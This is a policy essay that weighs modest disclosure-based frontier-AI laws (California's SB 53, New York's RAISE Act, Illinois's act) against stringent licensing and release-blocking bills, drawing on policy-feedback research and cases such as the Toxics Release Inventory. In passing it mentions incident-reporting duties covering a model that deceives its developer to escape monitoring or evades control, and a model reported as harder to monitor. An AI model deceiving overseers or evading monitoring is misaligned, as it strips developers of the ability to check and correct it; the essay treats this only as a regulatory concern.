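# Modest or Stringent AI Safeguards: The Trade-off Between Strength and Durability

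## The choice, and the laws it concerns

Laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, differ in how much they require of the few companies that build them. A modest measure mainly requires disclosure, through published safety plans, reports on new models and incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. A stringent measure can stop or reshape development, through licensing, binding safety standards, power to block a release, strict liability, or limits on the pace of development. Advocates of AI safety law have limited political capital and disagree over how to use it. Stringent measures protect more while they are in force, but they may be harder to pass and may not last as long, because opponents could repeal them.

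California's legislature tried both approaches in consecutive years. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers responsible for the dangers of their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, which mostly requires developers to describe how they handle those dangers.

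### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model or using it in-house for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

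In his veto message, Newsom objected less to the severity of these duties than to the choice of models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even in harmless uses. Newsom then convened a group of academics, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based SB 53 on that report. SB 53 changed the content of the duties but did not meet the objection about small models. It has the same computing threshold as the vetoed bill and puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million.

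The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) left out most of what had made its predecessor stringent:

- The duty of care. SB 1047 required reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, and banned release where such a risk remained. SB 53 sets no level of acceptable risk.
- The shutdown capability, along with the other duties that applied before training began.
- Outside audits, which SB 1047 would have required every year from 2026.
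- Most of the liability. Under SB 1047 the state attorney general could have sued for damages, including punitive damages. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that means $10 million and then $30 million. SB 53 provides for a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. Neither text relieves a developer of its duties under other law, so ordinary lawsuits over harm remain possible.

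SB 53 also lacks two provisions of SB 1047. One was for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved regulations under the bill. The other would have required data-centre operators to check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model.

SB 53 kept the parts that produce information. Large developers must still publish a safety plan, now called a "frontier AI framework", and may still redact trade secrets from it. Developers must still report serious incidents to the state, but within 15 days instead of 72 hours. They still may not retaliate against whistleblowers, but the protection now covers only employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents. SB 53 also added a requirement that large developers send the state regular confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their own models internally,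 before any public release.

One clause goes beyond disclosure by requiring a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not. However, the developer writes the framework, so it can limit its obligations under this clause by promising little. It may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

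Much of this narrowing happened while SB 53 was in the legislature. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September 2025 hearing, called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and listed the changes lawmakers had made to meet opponents' concerns. They had removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic, which the law covers, supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

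### Two scales

Stringency is how much a rule makes a developer change what it builds, tests or releases. SB 1047 was stringent because it could have required a developer to keep a finished model off the market. SB 53 is less stringent, but still somewhat so, because a company that must publish its safety tests may run more of them.

Durability is how long a rule stays in force and is applied after power changes hands. The definition includes application because a new administration can leave a statute in force but stop enforcing it or dismiss the staff who would.

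The strength of a rule does not determine how long it lasts. Since 1962, American law has barred companies from selling a new drug until they have shown regulators that it works. This requirement is among the strongest forms of product regulation, and it has outlasted many changes of government. In his executive order of October 2023, by contrast, President Biden mostly asked AI developers for information about large training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An executive order is easier to undo than a statute, so a rule's legal form affects its durability, whatever the rule requires.

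Advocates nonetheless often have to trade strength against durability. The costs of a strict rule fall on a small number of wealthy companies, and the more the rule costs them, the more reason they have to fight it, first in the legislature and then in court, in Congress and at the next election. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company above SB 53's $500 million threshold. An order to withhold a finished model could cost far more. Winning the other party's support also usually requires concessions on a bill's provisions, but a law that both parties wrote has fewer opponents when power shifts. Two members of Congress who released a bipartisan federal draft in 2026 argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". However, a strict rule may also give more people a reason to defend it.

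California's experience shows only part of this trade-off. Wiener gave up stringency to get a bill signed, but no one can observe whether SB 53 will outlast the stricter SB 1047, because SB 1047 never took effect. The companies and politicians who can block a strict bill are often the ones who could later repeal it, which suggests that a law that passes more easily will also last longer, but this is an inference.

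### The three state laws

New York followed a similar path in a single act. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 in a form much closer to SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, that version prohibited deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, which substantially overhauled the act and brought it close to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois then adopted the same template in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and added audits.

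| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; the heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
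| What they publish | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | Safety framework; transparency reports | As in California, plus audit findings |
| Which incidents they report | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring | Closely similar | Same as California |
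| How fast | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits and some other duties from 1 January 2028 |

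The laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Most reportable incidents therefore involve harm that has already happened. But even if no harm has occurred, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more widely. It would have counted the theft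 of a model, or a critical failure of the controls on it, whenever the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

New York and California differ more in their institutions than in what developers must publish. The amended RAISE Act places a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that this office can make rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final New York law, unlike California's, contains no whistleblower protections.

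Illinois has gone furthest, with an audit requirement that the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes as having no analog in California or New York. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the state Senate passed, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has done what the act requires, including following its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe.

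None of the three laws gives a state the power to keep a model off the market because it is dangerous. The Illinois bill bars a large developer from operating in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day. By the definitions above, all three laws are modest, and Illinois's is the most stringent.

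### Preemption and timelines

Federal law can override a state law even if the state's legislature never changes it, which is called preemption. A federal floor sets a minimum standard that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling forbids states from going further. SB 53 has a clause saying that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, and SB 1047 had the same clause.

Congress has considered preempting state AI laws both with and without federal replacements. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip from a budget bill a proposed ten-year moratorium on those laws, which would have put little in their place. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower proposal in 2026, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that the draft would bar states for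 three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but let them regulate how people use AI systems. That would probably suspend much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The draft would impose similar publication and reporting duties at the federal level. It would also require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors every six months to judge whether their efforts to reduce catastrophic risks were adequate, a judgment Illinois does not require. The draft has not become law, but it shows that preemption can end a state rule and raise stringency at the same time.

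Timelines, or estimates of how soon AI capable of catastrophic harm will arrive, determine which years of protection matter most. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, and the audits that California's lawmakers cut from SB 53 would have begun in 2030. Both dates are too late for someone who expects such AI in 2027, but for someone who expects it in 2035, either date leaves years for auditors to learn the work and for legislators to correct the rules.

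## The case for modest measures that build defenders

Supporters of modest laws argue that a weak law in force protects people more than a strong bill that fails. They also argue that a law gains defenders over time, because officials, businesses and researchers build jobs and routines around it and then resist attempts to repeal it.

### Taking the bill on offer

In June 2025, while New York's RAISE Act was waiting for the governor's signature, *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) criticised commentators who agreed that AI could cause mass deaths but opposed the bills aimed at that danger. The commentators had objected to vague terms such as "unreasonable", state enforcers without enough money or expertise, and costs that weigh more on small firms. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who is sceptical of most AI regulation, did not think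 these objections were wrong, but argued that almost any law has the same faults. On this view, opposing a bill because of them makes sense only if the critic can describe a better one and has reason to think a legislature will pass it.

Salib saw no prospect of Congress passing AI safety regulation during President Trump's four-year term, because the administration openly opposed it. Salib noted that language models had gone "from being useless curiosities to elite computer programmers" in the same length of time. Waiting was therefore risky, while passing one state law left most options open, because Congress could still preempt the states later if they produced conflicting rules.

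Part of this argument has held up. Salib expected other states to copy a well-drafted law instead of writing incompatible ones, and New York and Illinois have since converged on California's template. But the argument is against holding out for a better bill, however strong the current one is. Salib used it to defend both SB 1047 and the original, stricter version of the RAISE Act. Anyone who agrees should take a stringent bill whenever it has the votes. The argument favours modest laws only because those are the ones governors have been willing to sign. Salib also did not claim that a law would create its own supporters.

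The academics whom Governor Newsom convened after his veto came closer to the long-term argument. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill, but it argued that early design choices matter because they can create "enduring path dependencies", meaning that later decisions build on them and make them hard to undo. It also recommended policies that generate evidence, because developers disclosed little about their models, the science of testing them was immature, and lawmakers needed better information to regulate well. Reports of harmful incidents, for example, could show which dangers existing agencies can already handle and where an agency needs new authority.

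Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes SB 53 as based on the belief that disclosure can create "the information infrastructure that future AI policy will need". On this view, a modest law is useful even if it prevents no accidents, provided it survives long enough for someone to use the disclosures.

### How a law acquires defenders

Policy feedback is the effect of a law on the politics that later sustains or destroys it. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics", and *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) describes several ways this can happen.

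The process often starts when a law gives people new money, work or authority, which they then organise to keep. American Civil War veterans, for example, organised to demand better pensions after Congress had begun to make them more generous. Sometimes the law also makes organising easier. Swedish unions administered unemployment funds, which gave workers a reason to join, and union membership rose quickly in the countries that used this design.

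Meanwhile, officials learn how to run the programme, which affects what the government can do next. When the Depression came, Sweden already had public works programmes and could expand them into a wider job-creation policy. Britain had built offices for paying unemployment benefits, and found it easier to pay more benefits than to start public works.

Finally, people outside government make commitments they cannot easily reverse. American workers pay for the pensions of people who have already retired, and expect the next generation to pay for theirs. A switch to private savings would have forced one generation to pay twice, for its parents and for itself, and Pierson gives this as one reason President Reagan could not restructure the system. Margaret Thatcher did move British pensions towards private provision. Labour and Conservative governments had alternated too often in the 1960s and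 1970s for Britain's earnings-related scheme to mature, so fewer people had planned their lives around it.

The British case shows that measures need time to build defenders. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade, before they have had time to build a constituency. The oldest of the AI disclosure laws, SB 53, has been in force for less than a year.

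Pierson offers some encouragement to supporters of weak laws. He expected feedback to matter most where few interest groups exist yet, because groups with a small early advantage tend to keep it. In the early 1960s, for example, the US federal government did relatively little for the women's movement, but it helped set up a network of state commissions that subsidised communication among activists and influenced which organisations formed. AI developers and their trade associations already lobby heavily, but AI auditing is a young field, and a modest law could influence how auditors organise.

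The theory is better at explaining laws that lasted than at predicting which ones will. Pierson himself called the research "mostly anecdotal" and wrote that nobody knew how common these effects were. Twenty years later, Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* quoted a complaint that researchers had mostly studied cases in which feedback had occurred. A study of Social Security or veterans' benefits cannot show how many other laws created benefits without gaining defenders.

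### Airlines and taxes

We can therefore learn as much from failures as from successes, and *Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) compares the two. It studies reforms meant to benefit the general public at the expense of organised interests, which is also how supporters would describe AI safety law. Its clearest contrast is between airline deregulation in 1978 and the Tax Reform Act of 1986.

Before 1978 the federal Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress ended most of these controls and set a date for abolishing the board. Airlines reorganised their routes around hub airports, and new carriers bought aircraft and entered the market expecting to set their own fares. Any airline that later wanted protection from competition had no board to appeal to and would have faced rivals whose businesses depended on the new rules. Kamarck's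 *Reinventing Reform* quotes Patashnik's conclusion that deregulation "destroyed the structural underpinnings of the old policy subsystem".

The 1986 tax reform began with more goodwill. Congress removed many special tax breaks and used the revenue to lower rates for millions of people, and policy experts praised the result. But each taxpayer gained only a modest amount and had little reason to follow tax bills closely, while every industry that had lost a tax break had a strong reason to ask for it back. Congress also left its procedures for writing tax law unchanged, so lobbyists could use the same channels as before. Even George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president. By 2005, according to Kamarck, Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which hindered or reversed parts of the reform. The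 reversal was incomplete, and Mehrotra and Bayer describe the act as unravelling but do not claim that later Congresses completely overturned it.

The two cases give only qualified support to modest laws. Airline deregulation lasted partly because it changed the industry so thoroughly that reversing it would have been expensive. It also removed restrictions, whereas an AI safety law adds them, so the companies covered by such a law have less reason to support it. Government Executive's *The Vulnerability of ‘Reform’* (2010) reported a lecture in which Patashnik found the same pattern in private pension law and the market for sulphur dioxide permits. Reforms lasted where they produced economic incentives, new institutions and major private investment. A disclosure law can have these effects only if people come to rely on the information disclosed.

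### The Toxics Release Inventory

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), a comparative study of laws that require organisations to publish information, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that such laws start at a political disadvantage. A company knows what reporting costs and may fear embarrassment, while the people who could use the information are scattered and may not know it exists. Without pressure from users, a disclosure system tends to fall behind as companies and technologies change.

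Some disclosure systems nevertheless improved, by covering more, becoming more accurate or attracting more users. They tended to have organised groups that used the information on behalf of others, and sometimes the companies disclosing it also gained from better reporting. American financial reporting had both. Investors and analysts wanted reliable accounts, accountants earned a living by checking them, and companies with credible accounts could raise money more cheaply. Mortgage reporting depended more on activists. A 1975 law required banks to publish where they made home loans, and community groups used the data to press the banks over neglected neighbourhoods. In 1989 Congress expanded the reports to include the race, sex and income of applicants.

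The closest parallel to AI safety disclosure is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of industrial pollution. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law required manufacturing plants that handled more than a set amount of any listed chemical to report each year how many pounds of it they released into air, water and land, but it did not limit those releases. It also required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to put the reports in a database that anyone could search.

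In 1988 the chemical company Monsanto, knowing that its emissions figures would soon be public, promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent by the end of 1992. Newspapers ranked the worst polluters when the first national figures came out in 1989. Environmental groups built their own tools for searching the database, and state agencies used it to choose targets for pollution prevention. The EPA nearly doubled the list of chemicals that plants had to report in 1994 and added seven industries in 1997, including electric utilities and metal mining. Reported releases from the original industries fell by nearly half by the end of the 1990s. Plants often estimated their releases, so some of that fall probably came from changes in how they made the estimates rather than from real cuts.

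The inventory's users then had to defend it. In December 2006 the EPA, under President George W. Bush, let more plants use a short form that named a chemical without giving quantities. It raised the limit for using the form from 500 pounds of waste containing the chemical per year to 5,000 pounds, of which a plant could release up to 2,000 into the environment. The agency presented the change as a way to reduce paperwork. It had received more than 100,000 public comments, nearly all opposed, and had dropped another plan to collect reports only every other year. Twelve states sued in 2007. In March 2009 Congress restored the old reporting rules in a spending bill that President Obama signed.

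This is good evidence that a disclosure law can acquire defenders, including other governments, but weaker evidence that those defenders can win unaided. They failed to stop the 2006 rule, and the restoration came only after Democrats won the presidency and enlarged their majorities in Congress. The inventory had also been running for almost two decades by then. Governments have reversed other disclosure rules outright.

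The inventory also gave people figures they could compare, which the AI laws mostly do not provide. A resident could look up a named factory, see how many pounds of a chemical it had released, and compare that with the previous year's figure or another plant's. An AI developer's safety framework is a long document that the developer writes in its own terms and may partly redact. Incident reports under SB 53 go to the state and are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders will see mainly anonymised summaries. Readers can check whether a company has published a framework, but they will find it much harder to compare two companies' risks or to tell whether either has improved.

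### Who would defend the AI laws

State officials are the most obvious potential defenders, because repeal would take away part of their work. New York's new AI office is more likely to become one than California's agencies are, since its power to make rules will require its staff to develop expertise they would not otherwise need. California has divided the work among its Office of Emergency Services, its Department of Technology and its attorney general, none of which exists mainly to oversee frontier AI. Pierson expected programmes to build specialised government skills mainly where officials had to do intrusive and complex work, and filing company reports is neither intrusive nor complex.

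Officials could make the reports more valuable by sharing them across states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If they did, agencies in states with no frontier AI law would have a reason to oppose repeal of New York's law, much as a dozen states went to court over the pollution data.

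Researchers and journalists have a weaker stake in the laws, though a specialist literature on them already exists. For example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Scott Singer, who had helped lead and write the California Report, joined Ziosi and others in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is implementing SB 53. Such people would notice an attempt to weaken the law and could explain what the public would lose. But few of them would lose their livelihoods, and some of the information would probably remain available, because several developers published safety policies before any law required it.

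Companies that already comply are a more powerful group, and some have publicly supported these laws. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the framework that the three states share as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard. A company that has paid to comply may want its competitors to remain bound by the same duties.

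However, a company can want those duties without caring which government imposes them. OpenAI's position is consistent with a federal law that copies the state rules and forbids states from going further. Developers also have much less invested in compliance than airlines had in their new routes. If a state repealed its law, a developer could stop updating its framework and lose almost nothing. Companies are therefore likely to defend the present level of disclosure against stricter rules or a confusing mix of state rules, but less likely to defend it against repeal.

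### Auditors as a profession with a stake

Auditors could be more dependable, because a legal requirement for audits brings them paying clients. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that could help establish them in California. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

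Under feedback theory, registration is only a first step. Firms that register have a reason to train staff, agree on methods and look for clients. Once they employ enough people, they can form a professional association, which will oppose proposals to end audits. Accounting is a precedent. In 1933 Congress required companies that sold securities to the public to have independent accountants certify their financial statements, and accountants have had a stake in that requirement ever since.

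The demand for AI audits is less certain than the supply of auditors. The California laws, as Newsom's office described them, set out who may audit and how. The clear obligation to buy a yearly audit comes from Illinois, does not start until 2028, and applies to only a few large companies, which may be too few clients to support much of a profession. But SB 813 covers AI systems more generally, and insurers or government purchasers could add to the demand if they began to ask for audits.

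An auditing profession would also defend its own interests, which may differ from the public's. Auditors gain when the law requires more audits, but not necessarily when audits are harder to pass, particularly if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois's rules on auditors' independence may limit this problem. Even so, the profession could help an audit requirement survive for decades while the audits became a formality.

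### Thin benefits and new opponents

The most serious objection to this strategy is that AI disclosure has the features Patashnik associates with failure. In the Niskanen Center interview, he warned about policies that spread their benefits widely while imposing large losses on particular groups. He also said that coalitions are harder to build around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease than around benefits people can see, even when the rules do a great deal of good. A prevented catastrophe is similarly hard to see. If SB 53 led a developer to fix a dangerous flaw, people outside the company might never know.

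Patashnik and Zelizer concede that laws with diffuse benefits, such as the Clean Air Act, can last. But they argue that the people who benefit directly rarely organise effectively, because each has too little at stake. Such laws usually gain support by shifting power between institutions or by giving substantial resources to the organisations that deliver a service. This is a reason to focus on auditors and regulators. It also suggests that publication duties alone will attract few defenders, and that a mostly symbolic law will leave the politics much as it was.

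Laws can also strengthen their opponents. Galvin and Thurston point out in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that some policies never take hold and that others produce negative feedback, which erodes them. Pierson gives an American example from the early 1970s, when Congress passed regulatory laws that applied across many industries. Executives who had lobbied for their own industries found they had common interests and formed or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable to fight for those interests.

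Political scientists describe three ways in which a policy can undermine itself, and each could apply to AI disclosure:

- Organised groups suffer losses that they did not expect. A developer might accept a duty to publish its framework and turn against the law when plaintiffs quote the framework in a lawsuit.
- Politicians exploit voters' fear of losses. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, and charged richer beneficiaries up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum, support collapsed even among poorer people who stood to gain, and Congress repealed the law about 16 months after passing it. Opponents of an AI law could make similar claims about lost jobs or a lost race with China.
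- Alternatives become available. Three working state laws give Congress a model for a federal replacement, which could be stronger or weaker than the laws it displaces.

Even a modest law can attract this kind of opposition. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that SB 53 became a top target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it, despite lawmakers' concessions to industry. A stricter law would probably have provoked a more determined campaign, since developers would have had more to lose. But opponents who dislike state regulation of AI on principle, or who want a single national rule, had reason to attack even a light state law. SB 53 therefore had active opponents before its reporting duties began and before most of its possible defenders had a stake in keeping it.

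Advocates can respond by choosing different provisions within a modest law. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, urge analysts to ask before a law passes whether it is likely to build supportive constituencies, as well as whether it has the votes. By that test, a yearly audit deserves more political effort than a longer list of documents to publish, because it creates paid work that would disappear on repeal. A regulator with its own staff deserves more than a new duty for an existing office, and figures that outsiders can compare deserve more than a narrative report. But these provisions cost developers more and are harder to pass. California removed the audit requirement from SB 53 to reduce opposition, although it was the part of the bill most likely to create a profession with a reason to defend the law.

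## The case for stringent measures, even if they may be reversed

Advocates who would rather push for licensing, binding standards or a ban than for disclosure worry less about how long a law lasts. They argue that a disclosure law cannot stop a dangerous release, however long it survives, and that work on weak bills takes time away from strong ones. They also argue that a strong rule does good even if a later government repeals it, and that a strong demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. These advocates had few bills to support for most of 2025, but by December 2026 Congress had several.

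### What the bills of late 2026 would do

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who tests the models and what a developer must do before release.

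- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It relies on private firms called independent verification organisations to check developers, and it sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This bill also relies on independent verifiers.
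- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before a company released them or used them internally, and the models would have to meet standards set by the government. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

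The SAFE AI draft would also let the government limit the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, could require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources it uses to develop models, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their own successors. The sponsors present the blocking power more narrowly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes it as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

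Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of her bill in July. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, that version allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, potentially far more than SB 53 does. The Commerce Secretary could also have suspended the development, release or internal use of any model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Provisional orders would have lapsed after about 45 days, and final orders would generally have lasted up to 90 days, with renewals. Trahan's November revision added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

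Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) quoted Sanders describing superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control. Sanders wants the ban on superintelligence to be permanent, whereas a licensing system lets a developer release any model that passes.

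### Disclosure cannot stop a dangerous release

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, shows how little a disclosure law can require. Musk has often warned that superintelligence could threaten human existence. Yet Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reported that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones framework" that describes its safety practices briefly and in general terms. Its competitors typically publish much more. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, saw no realistic way for California to make xAI match them, because a company meets the law's requirements once its document covers the listed topics.

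Bullock still approves of SB 53's light touch and proposes better disclosure as the remedy. The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks. Such a rule could probably fix the problem with xAI's document.

But it would not give anyone the power to act on what they learned from the document. Bullock found this gap even in the draft's audit provisions, which were stronger than any state's. An auditor could judge a developer's protections inadequate, but it was unclear whether the developer would then have to improve them.

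On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration invoked export controls, which were written for other purposes, to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw public access altogether. Bullock criticised the government for improvising with powers of doubtful legality and giving the company no due process. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes a gentler intervention, in which OpenAI limited the launch of a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model for broad release.

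These episodes support the argument, because it took government pressure to hold the models back. They also show that an administration willing to intervene can sometimes do so without a new AI law. A law would matter most under a less willing administration, and it could give companies a fair process and a way to appeal.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes going beyond disclosure by having CAISI or a licensed private auditor check, before a release, whether a model could cause catastrophic harm and whether its safeguards are good enough. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement binds "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than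 a new industry of private assessors, since only about five companies build frontier models.

Testing is also getting harder. Irwin reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. An understaffed regulator could approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence in it.

The first argument is right that disclosure alone cannot stop a release, but a regulator that could block releases would still need the information that disclosure laws produce. Incident reports and published test results would help it decide which models to examine first.

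### Time spent on weak bills

The second argument is that pursuing modest measures takes staff, donors' money and legislators' attention away from stringent ones. An organisation that spends months negotiating a transparency bill has less time to work on licensing or a ban. This is a serious loss for people who think superintelligence could kill everyone and could arrive soon. They doubt that a weak law would prevent extinction on its own, and they may not have time to pass a weak law first and a strong one later.

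Some who hold this view concede that supporting a weak bill can have almost no downside. An organisation that spends most of its time campaigning for a ban can publish a statement in favour of SB 53 in an afternoon. No stronger bill was competing with SB 53 or the RAISE Act when many such organisations endorsed them. The main risk is that some people may wonder why a group that wants to halt AI development is praising a reporting requirement.

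Drafting, lobbying and negotiating take far more effort, though advocates can reuse some of it. Bullock found that parts of the Great American AI Act copied SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. That draft became the FRONTIER Act in July, and by November Trahan had revised it again. Work on a state disclosure law thus contributed to a federal bill that includes a power to block a release. It is less clear whether passing a weak law makes a strong one more likely. Psychologists have tested whether people who agree to a small request will then accept a larger one, with mixed results.

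Weak bills can also compete directly with strong ones for time in Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. When so few bills get a vote, a weak one may take the place of a strong one. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A lawmaker looking for an AI safety bill to sponsor could have chosen either, so Anthropic's draft might well have drawn support away from the FRONTIER Act.

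Opportunity cost is a good reason for an organisation to spend most of its staff time on stronger bills, but not to stay silent about a weak bill that has enough votes to pass, unless that bill would displace a stronger one.

### What a strong rule leaves behind

The third argument is that a strong rule protects people while it is in force, and this could outweigh the durability of a weaker one. Suppose a licensing law cuts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe by 40 percent but is repealed after three years, while a disclosure law cuts it by 5 percent and lasts for twenty. If the risk is small and the same every year, the licensing law removes the equivalent of 1.2 years of risk (0.4 × 3) and the disclosure law removes 1.0 (0.05 × 20). If Congress repealed the licensing law after two years, that law would remove only 0.8, less than the disclosure law.

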